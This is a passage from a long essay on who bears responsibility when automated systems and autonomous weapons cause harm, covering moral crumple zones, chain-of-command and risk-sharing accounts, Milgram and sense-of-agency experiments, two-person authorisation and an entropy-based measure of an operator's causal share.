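Sparrow worried that there would be nobody to blame, whereas the anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that people will find someone to blame anyway. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

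One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off emergency pumps that they should have left running. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident started, and had kept the reactor running. In the headlines, the accident was put down to "human error", which referred to the operators' error.

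Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish adds that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

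Elish does not claim that this happens every time. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. She concludes that operators are most at risk of blame when an accident is public from the start and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

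Her evidence is largely press coverage and, as she acknowledges, concerns public perceptions of blame. The official inquiries into both disasters discussed faulty design or training. The pilots and the plant operators also made real mistakes, so some of the blame was fair. After the Patriot accidents, the operators largely escaped punishment. A moral crumple zone is therefore a risk of automated systems, and other people can avoid that risk by waiting for the inquiry.

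### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish writes that attention shifted to the driver within days. Video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down into her lap shortly before the impact, and the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but charges against the driver were possible.

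Two months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary findings that the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Elish reports that the Volvo's system would have been expected to stop the car in time if it had been left on.

In its final report, in November 2019, the Board gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation, and it attributed these failures to a poor safety culture. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In March 2019, prosecutors had decided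 there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The driver was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked if she had been doing it. But Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking and rely on one bored person to replace it, and she was the only one prosecuted. She was also by far the easiest person to trace, because a camera had recorded her face in the seconds before the crash and there was no such recording of the meetings where Uber made its decisions.

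A company could respond to the Tempe crash by making its safety drivers feel more responsible, for instance with a pledge before each shift and a photograph of Herzberg on the dashboard. This might keep some drivers off their phones, but it would do nothing about the brakes. The next driver to hit someone would feel worse about a death that the company could have prevented more easily than she could.

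The sergeant who operates the loitering munition is in an even weaker position. If the army shows her the aftermath clearly so that she understands what her work involves, as advocates of better interfaces recommend, she will feel guilty about a flaw in the classifier that she knew nothing about. Sparrow himself warned against this kind of misplaced guilt. Designers therefore have to establish who controls an outcome before they try to make anyone feel responsible for it. Elish suggests a related change to certification, which would assess how people and machines work together instead of approving the software alone.

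### Responsibility above the operator

If control lies with the company or the army, perhaps responsibility does too. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the chain of command already solves Sparrow's problem. A military hierarchy distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each may do on their own initiative. If an autonomous weapon operates within this hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for its actions. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise holds that a chain of command remains culpable if it fields a system whose behaviour it cannot predict.

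Armies have long experience of answering for subordinates whom they cannot fully predict, but the chain of command can fail in practice even if it works in theory. *A Moral Bind?* argues that philosophers pay too little attention to how military institutions behave, since commanders often have incentives that undermine assignments of responsibility. For example, a general who has staked his career on a new weapon has a reason to avoid concluding that he was wrong to use it.

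Organisations also affect what their members know. US drones have accidentally killed civilians in Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that calling these deaths "honest errors" unjustifiably excuses the people involved, and they point to practices within the US military that distort what its members know. Ignorance usually counts as an excuse, so an organisation that keeps its members ignorant would be excusing them in advance. The word "possibly" disappeared from the report about the family in the van, perhaps because superiors disliked hearing it.

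The supplier and the army may themselves be responsible. The engineer, the major and the sergeant each had only part of the relevant knowledge, but the two organisations had all of it between them. They can also change their procedures and afford to compensate the drillers' families. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that anyone who finds a responsibility gap must either look only for responsible individuals, in which case the gap is the old problem of many hands, or accept that a collective can be responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly argue that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology.

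Holding an organisation responsible would meet only part of Sparrow's standard. Investigators can trace a death to an army and courts can make a company pay, but neither can feel responsible. Someone has to do that on the organisation's behalf, as the colonel did when he apologised at the Tornado's base. No particular person was responsible for Uber's safety culture, which is probably one reason it was poor.

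Merel Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014) argues most directly that design alone cannot settle who is responsible. It argues that whether we consider people responsible for a robot's behaviour depends on continuing negotiations among those involved about what the technology should do and what responsibility means. Its main example is how drones reopened these negotiations within the US armed forces. *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) also treats responsibility as a set of practices.

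This view is surely right about how people come to be *considered* responsible. The engineer thought the army was responsible for where it used its weapons, and the army might have disagreed. A design is one contribution to the negotiation, and a supplier can use it to its own advantage, for example by adding a "confirm" button so that the operator appears to have decided. But negotiators can get the answer wrong. If the supplier, the army and the ministry all agree to blame the sergeant, she can still rightly reply that she had neither control nor knowledge.

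### Sharing out the risk

Simpson and Müller think that finding a responsible person matters less than Sparrow supposes. They want to know whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Every engineered system has what they call a tolerance level, the reliability it ought to have. A bridge should carry ordinary traffic in ordinary weather, but making it withstand rain that falls once in 300 years would waste money. If such rain destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame.

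For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level would include how reliably it attacks only combatants. Public authorities would have to set and enforce the level, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapon within the specified conditions. Any of them could be to blame for failing to do their part. If they all did their part and the level allowed, say, one dead civilian for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller accept this as a gap in blame, which is narrower than a gap in responsibility. For example, the maker of a malaria drug with rare side effects may owe compensation to the patients it harms, even if it was right to sell the drug.

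They then ask why a civilian should put up with such a weapon when only the soldiers who stay at home seem to benefit. Their answer adapts an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
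| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing the minority saves more lives than an equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of everyone else. The unequal reduction seems acceptable because nobody ends up worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could also reduce risk unequally. The weapons would remove the danger to one side's soldiers and could reduce the danger to the other side's civilians, though by less. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon pose less risk to those civilians than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. Experts disagree about how often weapons will meet the first requirement, and Simpson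 and Müller don't claim to know.

The drilling rig example shows a weakness in that condition. Suppose that crewed aircraft hunting the rocket launchers would kill thirty civilians in a year, one of them a driller, and that the munition would kill twelve, eight of them drillers. The munition would meet the condition because it would kill far fewer civilians overall, even though it would kill eight times as many drillers. Simpson and Müller themselves say that precautions must aim at the safety of each affected person, and by that principle using the munition sacrifices a minority. A regulator would have to consider whom the weapon tends to kill by mistake as well as how many.

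If they are right, Sparrow was wrong to demand a responsible person for every death. Investigators would still have plenty to trace. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug is within its tolerance level, because that depends on how many other patients had them. Likewise, the deaths of three drillers don't show whether a munition is within its own. To find out, someone would have to count the rigs and launchers that all such munitions encountered. An official would also have had to decide how many mistakes were acceptable, and could feel responsible for that decision and know exactly what it was.

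### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener, who also worked on the proposal for anticipatory oversight, sees the opposite problem to Sparrow's. He argues that when artificial intelligence causes harm, many people are responsible, and that the difficulty is how to deal with them all.

By responsibility he means answerability, the same no-fault duty to explain oneself as in that proposal. On his account, people have this duty if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against it. In his example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that it had nothing to do with him. They can demand that he say what happened and how he tried to prevent it. It may be enough for him to say briefly that he did his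 best and the accident was beyond his control.

Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that if we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason still applies and we should do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver tried but failed to keep pedestrians safe, so the next best thing is to answer to the child's family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a proof, and acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility.

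Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with software. The engineers who wrote the program, the testers, the officials who checked that it met the standards, the designers of the display and the users all played a part in the accident, and each of them is answerable if they also had an obligation to guard against it. In the drilling rig case, the engineer and the sergeant, as well as the major, could owe the families an explanation.

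It is less clear that each of them *caused* the deaths in the way that the driver caused the child's. The driver's lorry hit her, whereas a tester who ran the required tests merely failed to find a fault. In practice, a family that receives nine sincere explanations, each from someone who did their best, may also feel that they have not heard from the person who decided. Sparrow said that relatives should learn who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, but the many reasons they would hear under Kiener's account may not include a reason for killing their son.

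### What would defeat the standard

Only the responsibility gap would defeat Sparrow's standard outright, and only for some weapons. If nobody is responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon chooses to do, no record can identify the responsible person, and anyone whom the design led to feel responsible would be mistaken. But this applies only to a weapon whose choices are its own in a much stronger sense than when a classifier mistakes rigs for launchers. Engineers who accept the argument can refuse to build such a weapon, and the standard would still apply to everything else they build. Noorman's argument shows only that designers cannot decide who is responsible by themselves and expect everyone else to accept their answer.

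The remaining views would change whom the standard applies to. If Elish is right, designers should begin with whoever controls the outcome, which may leave the operator with less to feel responsible for. Schulzke would extend the standard up the chain of command, and Kiener to everyone who had a duty to prevent the harm. Simpson and Müller would stop requiring that someone be to blame for every death and would concentrate on the people who set, meet and enforce the tolerance level. In the case of the munition, any of these changes would extend the standard to the supplier's managers and the officials who bought the weapon, and under most of the changes the sergeant would bear fairly little responsibility.

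## Do distance, automation and shared work weaken felt responsibility?

If the suppliers and officials behind a weapon answer for more of its mistakes than its operator does, Sparrow's standard requires them to feel that responsibility. This may be difficult, since they are further from the deaths than any operator and share the work with far more people. Cummings argues that distance, automation and shared work each make it easier for people to feel that what happens is not really their doing. Psychologists have studied all three, but often by measuring something other than felt responsibility, such as obedience or effort, and often in people who have never operated a drone.

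### Distance from the victim

Cummings's main evidence on distance comes from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told a volunteer, the "teacher", to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test. The teacher had to raise the voltage each time, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was working for Milgram and received no shocks. In most versions he protested loudly, and the experimenter told the teacher to continue.

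Cummings writes that 70% of teachers refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when he was out of contact. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked Milgram's results against his handwritten data sheets. Their counts suggest that she took the 70% from a version in which the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate.

| Where the learner was | Teachers who stopped before 450 volts | Share |
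|---|---|---|
| In the next room, not crying out | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| In the next room, crying out | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| In the same room, close behind the teacher | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| In the same room, with the teacher holding his hand to the plate | 28 of 40 | 70% |

Bringing the learner into the room therefore raised refusals from 35% to 60%, which is still a large effect. Haslam and colleagues also pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 teachers in all, and found that closeness reduced obedience even after controlling for 13 other differences between the versions.

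These numbers are hard to apply to a drone crew. Hearing the learner scream through a wall stopped only one more teacher than silence did, and no version had teachers watch him on a screen. A drone operator has a picture but no sound. Milgram's results give some reason to think that distance matters, but Sparrow can't use them to estimate how much a sharper camera would help.

Unlike distance from the victim, distance from the person giving the orders reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments. When the experimenter left and told the teacher to continue alone, 31 of 40 stopped early. When he let teachers choose the voltage, only one of 40 went to the maximum. A drone operator may be thousands of miles from the target while hearing her commander through a headset. Milgram's results suggest that this combination of distance from the victim and closeness to authority makes obedience more likely.

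Obedience is a poor measure of felt responsibility. Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, quotes an interview with a man who had followed orders to the end of an electric-shock experiment. Asked who was actually pushing the switch, he replied, "I was, but he kept insisting." He knew what he had done and disliked it, but thought the experimenter would not let him stop. Obedience would indicate a loss of felt responsibility if, as Milgram later proposed, obedient people enter an "agentic state" in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. But according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, this explanation has become increasingly unconvincing.

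Some teachers also doubted that the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions, teachers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. This complicates the results on distance. A man within arm's reach may be more convincing than a voice behind a wall, so some teachers may have stopped because they believed in the shocks, not because the victim was near. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than Milgram's published account suggests.

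Disbelief is unlikely to explain all the obedience. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Emilie Caspar describes experiments in which volunteers gave another person real shocks. Under orders, they felt less responsible than when they were free to choose, and showed less guilt, empathy and sense of agency. Of about 800 people she had tested, 27 disobeyed. This is better evidence about felt responsibility than Milgram's, but the experiments tested the effect of orders rather than distance.

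### Grossman and the reluctance to kill

Cummings also relies on Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers are less resistant to killing the further they are from the enemy. She reproduces his graph, in which resistance is high for close fighting with hands and knives and low for bombers and artillery, and reports his claim that almost nobody has refused to fire from long range.

Grossman thinks this resistance is innate. His main historical evidence is S. L. A. Marshall's claim that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in combat ever fired their weapons. American Heritage calls this "ratio of fire" the keystone of Marshall's achievement, but the evidence for it is doubtful. According to Spiller (1988), Marshall tried to prove doubtful propositions by stating them more forcefully. In *Killing for their Country* (2012), the military historian Robert Engen argues that Marshall's claim is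 demonstrably false and that the theory of an innate resistance has little support in biology or psychology.

Engen nonetheless finds Grossman's work on physical distance insightful, and that part of the theory does not require an innate resistance to killing. Killing may be easier from far away simply because people see less of what they are doing. Milgram thought that a bombardier knows his bombs cause suffering but has no emotional response to it because he sees nothing that would prompt one.

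The lack of refusals at long range could have other causes, though. Bomber and artillery crews work in teams, under orders, against targets that someone else has usually chosen, so comparing them with a soldier using a bayonet does not isolate the effect of distance. And a gunner who fires without hesitation may still feel responsible for the rest of his life if he learns that he hit a school.

### Timing an action and its effect

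Experiments on automation often measure the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action. Researchers can ask people whether they felt in control, but this only captures what people conclude when they think about it. To measure a more immediate feeling, many use an effect called *intentional binding*. When people deliberately press a key and hear a tone a fraction of a second later, they tend to experience the two as closer together in time than they were, whereas when the movement is involuntary, they tend to experience them as further apart. Researchers therefore ask people to estimate the gap, and take an underestimate as a sign that they felt they had caused the tone.

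Psychologists disagree about what this measures. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) treat it as a robust measure of the unreflective feeling of "I did that". Others suspect that people perceive any cause and its effect as close together, whether or not they intended anything. Even if it does measure that feeling, the feeling is not the same as responsibility. A driver who brakes too late has a strong sense of pressing the pedal but may think the accident was entirely the other driver's fault.

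Earlier experiments with this measure suggest that the amount of automation affects people's sense of agency. Didion and colleagues describe a study, also by Coyle, in which a little help from a computer preserved that sense but a lot of help reduced it, even when it helped people achieve their goals. They report that Berberian and others found much the same in 2012 with automated air traffic control.

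Didion and colleagues then tested what happens when a person gives an instruction and a computer carries it out. In their first experiment, 35 online participants each pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in half the rounds, and in the rest they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. They underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, so binding occurred there. But they overestimated the time between the voice and the movement, which suggests they had no sense of agency over the final result. Choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate.

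Moving a square serves little purpose, so the second experiment, with 47 people, used a simple game. The computer's voice now responded directly to the key press, and a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. Binding occurred between the key press and the voice, but again not between the voice and the movement. This time Didion and colleagues also asked participants to what extent they had caused the ghost's movement. Those who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused it, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not.

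Approving a strike that software proposes is rather like pressing the space bar, because the officer sets events in motion but the software has chosen the target. The comparison is imperfect because the software does not choose at random and the officer can refuse. Still, it suggests that she may feel little ownership of the result unless she had some part in choosing it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about bad outcomes. Players who could choose a direction almost never chose to lose points, and Didion and colleagues left out the few occasions when they did. Players who said they had caused the movement were therefore mostly claiming credit for a success. They might have been less willing to admit a mistake, which is what matters after a bad strike.

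Didion and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on instinct to make people take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions, and should encourage people to reflect and judge deliberately. This gives some support to the reflection machine, which would question operators before they act. But the players had no such machine. Their judgements differed from their instinctive feelings because the experimenters asked them a question afterwards.

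### A drone with one option left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether they felt responsible. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten flights, watching a 40-second video of each. Every flight ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and an alarm transferred control to the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

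Faas and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had at least one bad outcome. Afterwards, they rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with similar statements about the system and its developer.

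People with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and the ratings of those three groups did not differ significantly. The number of options also affected how much people thought they had caused the crash, could have prevented it and understood it. But the single option also produced the best decisions on the first nine flights, whereas reducing the options from six to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy.

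Participants with one option could only choose it or refuse to act, and refusing could not resolve the emergency. They had less control, so they were right to feel less responsible. Their response is therefore not evidence of the moral buffer Cummings describes, which distances people from something they are responsible for.

The other groups may have felt too much responsibility. Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, but people who had several options felt more responsible for it than people who had one. Presumably they thought another choice would have worked. Sparrow warned designers against this. A company could exploit the effect by adding a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues recognise the danger and say such pseudo-choices should not count as human oversight under the law.

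The study shows less clearly whether people with one option blamed the AI instead. Faas and colleagues write in the abstract that ratings of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. Their results agree for the developer, but for the AI they report a statistically significant difference between the groups with one and six options, without giving its direction. The direction matters because Cummings suspects that people pass responsibility to the computer. She could be right if people with one option rated the AI as more responsible and themselves as less so. Otherwise, they felt less responsible without thinking that the AI had become more so.

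The study has several limitations as evidence for weapons design. The participants were not trained operators, and nobody was hurt when a drone crashed. "I was responsible for the crash" could mean that a person caused it, that it was their job to prevent it or that they were to blame. After each decision, participants had to explain why they had chosen one option and not the others. This may have made them feel more responsible than an operator who moves straight on to the next alarm.

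Onlookers may also hold decision-makers less responsible when a computer has advised them. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarises research on biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants assigned less responsibility to a biased decision-maker who had input from an AI system, by about the same amount as for one with a human adviser. This fits Cummings's idea that people treat the computer as another member of the group, but fits less well with the moral crumple zone. However, participants were judging a described decision, not a public disaster with a company's reputation at stake.

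### Other people

The best-known evidence that groups weaken responsibility concerns *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with others (reviewed by Karau and Williams, 1993). However, someone who pulls less hard on a rope in a team of eight does not necessarily feel less responsible if the rope breaks and hurts somebody. Cummings, who cites the review, says it is less clear how working together through computers affects moral responsibility.

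Experiments on the sense of agency come somewhat closer to a drone crew's situation. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Pfister and others in which a leader pressed a button, a follower responded by pressing another, and the second press produced an outcome. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither showed it for the outcome. If this also happens in a real strike, the commander may feel that he made the pilot fire, while neither immediately feels that he caused the explosion.

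Working together does not always weaken felt responsibility. Didion and colleagues describe another experiment, by Obhi and Hall, in which two people pressed a button to start a tone. Both showed binding, although only the one who acted first said that they had caused the tone. Obhi and Hall suggested that the pair had formed a shared identity, a "we". This shared feeling did not appear when a computer replaced one of the people. A pilot and a sensor operator who have flown together for a year might well feel strongly that "we" killed someone, but neither is likely to include the software in that "we".

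Milgram's experiments suggest that who performs the final act matters more than how many people take part. In one version, the volunteer read out the word pairs while someone else gave the shocks. Only three of 40 volunteers refused to continue to the end, the lowest number in any of the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues analysed. In another, the volunteer gave the shocks while two other "teachers", who were working for Milgram, sat alongside and obeyed every order. Eleven of 40 refused, compared with 14 of 40 who worked alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. An analyst who reports what she sees on a video feed is more like the volunteer who read out the words than the one who gave the shocks, so she may need more help than the pilot to feel responsible for a strike.

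### Few people or two keys?

These findings matter for the choice between Cummings's small crews and Arkin's rule that two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must authorise an override. If Cummings is right about shared work, requiring a second person could make the first less careful.

The best argument for a second person comes from Milgram's 1965 paper. In one version of the experiment, two of the three teachers were again working for him, but this time they rebelled. One left the shock generator after 150 volts and the other after 210. Of the 40 volunteers who served as the third teacher, 36 also refused to go to the end. Milgram thought no other variation had undermined the experimenter's authority so effectively.

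He gave several possible reasons for this. The rebels showed that it was possible to refuse, that refusing was a natural reaction and that nothing terrible happened to those who did. He also mentioned a "dispersion of responsibility", which ended when the others left and the volunteer had to continue alone. This would mean that having companions had at first made it easier to continue. The volunteers' own accounts did not help much in choosing between these reasons. Of the 36 who refused, 27 said they would have stopped without the others' example, although only 14 of 40 had done so when there was nobody to follow.

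In Milgram's experiment the colleagues only set an example, whereas in Arkin's design either person can prevent the attack by withholding authorisation. How much this helps depends on whether they judge independently. Suppose an operator working alone would wrongly authorise one in ten of the attacks that should not go ahead. Two such operators judging independently would both authorise only one in a hundred. But if the second copied the first four times out of five and otherwise judged independently, the pair would wrongly authorise 0.10 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.10), or 8.2%, which is only slightly better than one operator alone. If sharing the decision also made each of them a little more careless, raising their individual error rate to 13%, the pair would wrongly authorise 10.7%, which is worse than one operator alone.

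These numbers are invented, but they show why the operator's superior should not hold the second key. Milgram's rebels were the volunteer's equals and had no power to order him to continue. A superior who wants to fire and asks the operator to turn the other key is more like the experimenter. An officer of equal rank in another unit, with her own view of the video feed, would be a better choice. She should also answer before she learns the operator's answer.

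If the superior has to be one of the two, someone with comparable authority should be free to object. In another version of Milgram's experiment, one experimenter told the teacher to continue and another told him to stop. Only four of 20 teachers went on to 450 volts. People seem to find it much easier to refuse when those in charge visibly disagree.

Cummings's advice and Arkin's design are also compatible to some extent, because the second key is only for rare attacks that override the weapon's rules. An army could leave ordinary decisions to a small crew and require a second person's approval only for these overrides. It could also give each person a separate question. The operator might vouch that the people on the screen are armed, and the second person that the attack is urgent enough to justify breaking the rule. Neither could then assume that the other had checked, and investigators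 would know what each had vouched for.

### An experiment that could settle it

An army would have to test these designs on trained operators to choose between them with any confidence. It could run simulated missions in which some operators decide alone, some share the decision with an equal and some share it with a superior. It could also vary whether the software proposes the target and whether operators must watch the aftermath. The missions should include strikes that a careful person would refuse, because Didion and colleagues' game could not show how people react to their own bad choices.

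Recruitment would be difficult. Faas and colleagues calculated that they needed 271 people to detect a medium-sized effect among four groups, and a military researcher may not find that many qualified drone operators available. It would help if each operator worked under every arrangement, in varying order, so that researchers could compare each person's answers across arrangements.

An experiment cannot ethically involve real deaths, but it can give mistakes real consequences. Each mistaken strike could take money from a charity the operator chose, or the operator could have to explain it to a panel of strangers the same afternoon. The panel would need to be the same for every arrangement, because having to justify a decision may itself change how carefully people make it.

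Above all, the researchers should know how much control each operator had over each outcome. They could make some bad outcomes avoidable and others not, as Faas and colleagues did on the tenth flight, and ask after each mission what the operator thinks he is responsible for. A high rating of responsibility after an unavoidable death would count against a design, as would a low rating after a death the operator could have prevented. If operators who shared the decision with an equal refused more bad strikes and still felt responsible for those they authorised, the army should adopt the second key. If they approved more bad strikes because they assumed the other person had checked, it should follow Cummings and let one person decide.

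## How much of the outcome does the operator decide?

Researchers running an experiment can arrange which bad outcomes an operator is able to prevent, but an army with a weapon in service has to work out how much difference its operators make from what they actually do. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to calculate this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018; final version 2020). They define a number between 0 and 1 for the share of an outcome that comes from the operator rather than the machine. It measures only causal responsibility. They wanted such a number partly because governments promise to keep a human in the loop without specifying how much that human should decide.

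### Uncertainty as a measure of influence

The measure uses *entropy*, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit because both outcomes are equally likely. An operator who fires in nine cases out of ten is easier to predict, so her choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If she always fires, the entropy is zero.

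Let X be the operator's choice, to fire or not, and let Y be the machine's output, "target" or "not a target". H(X) is the uncertainty about her choice for an observer who knows nothing about the case. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the machine's output. The operator's share is the second divided by the first:

H(X|Y) / H(X)

The operator's share is 0 if the machine's output fully predicts what she does, and 1 if the output does not help predict it at all.

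Suppose the machine labels half of all objects "target", and the operator follows both labels equally often. She then fires half the time, so H(X) is one bit. If she follows the machine 80% of the time, the uncertainty about her action that remains once the label is known is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, so her share is 0.72. If she follows it 95% of the time, her share is 0.29, and at 99% it is 0.08. Her share is much larger than the proportion of cases in which she overrules the machine, because someone who overruled it half the time would be acting independently of it.

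An analyst with records of many decisions can calculate the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of the two together minus the entropy of the machine's output. At 80%, this is 1.72 − 1, or 0.72. Two of the later papers on the model misprint it as H(X,Y) − H(X), which can give impossible scores. For example, an operator who fires at one object in ten, whatever the machine's output, would score 2.1 instead of 1.

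### A weapon with an ideal operator

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simple weapon that classifies each object it detects and leaves the operator to decide whether to fire. She has her own source of information, such as a camera where the machine uses radar. She also knows how reliable the machine is and combines the two sources perfectly. She needs less evidence of her own to fire when the machine labels an object a target than when it doesn't.

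They use *sensitivity* to mean how well a person or machine can tell targets from other things. It is the number of standard deviations between the average reading from a target and the average reading from anything else. They varied it from 0.6 to 3 for both the operator and the machine. An operator or machine with no bias towards either answer is right about 62% of the time at a sensitivity of 0.6, and about 93% of the time at 3.

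They also assumed that one object in five is a target, and that correctly holding fire on a non-target matters two-thirds as much as correctly firing on a target. Under these assumptions, firing is the better choice once the evidence is about 2.7 times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. The two-thirds weighting is odd for a weapon that could kill civilians, but they report that other values lead to the same conclusions, provided the values are the same for the operator and the machine.

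The operator's share of causal responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as she was, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as sensitive. She decided almost everything only if she was at least three times as sensitive as the machine. Her share was between 40% and 60% if the two were equally good, but between 60% and 80% if they were equally bad. A bad machine's advice is not worth much, so an incompetent operator working with one can have more causal responsibility than a competent operator working with a good machine.

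The operator's share of the outcome also depends on how much her priorities differ from the designers'. If they set the machine to fire far more readily than she would, she has reason to distrust its recommendations even when it identifies targets better than she does. With a machine three times as sensitive as its operator, a more than tenfold difference in how much evidence each required raised her share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

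Some of the model's assumptions overstate the operator's contribution. The sergeant who supervises the loitering munition sees the same infrared picture that the classifier has already analysed, so she probably contributes less than an operator with a separate sensor. The model also does not account for time, so it gives the same score to an operator who must authorise each shot and one who must stop it, since each can produce the same decisions. That difference mattered in the F/A-18 case, where nobody stopped the launch in time.

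### Students inspecting rectangles

People are not ideal operators, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how closely they match the predictions. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. They saw items one at a time, shown as rectangles, and decided whether each was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer, and four items in ten were defective. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Students earned a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

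The lengths of intact and defective items overlapped so much for half the students that the items were hard to tell apart, and overlapped less for the rest. Every student did 100 trials with a poor machine, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a good one, which was right 87%. The first 50 trials with each machine were mainly for practice.

In a second experiment, 30 students judged the harder rectangles with two machines that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to weigh mistakes the same way as the students' scoring. The other was set so cautiously that it flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the intact ones.

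| Student's ability | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% |
| High | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| High | Good | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Good but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98, but this comes from only six pairs of averages. A correlation also measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. The model was good at predicting which arrangements would give people more influence, but poor at predicting how much influence they would have when the machine was much better than they were.

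In that case, students overestimated their own ability and relied on the machine too little. In the first experiment, the students and the machine together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so the students would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the colour of the square. They took on nearly four times as much responsibility as was optimal.

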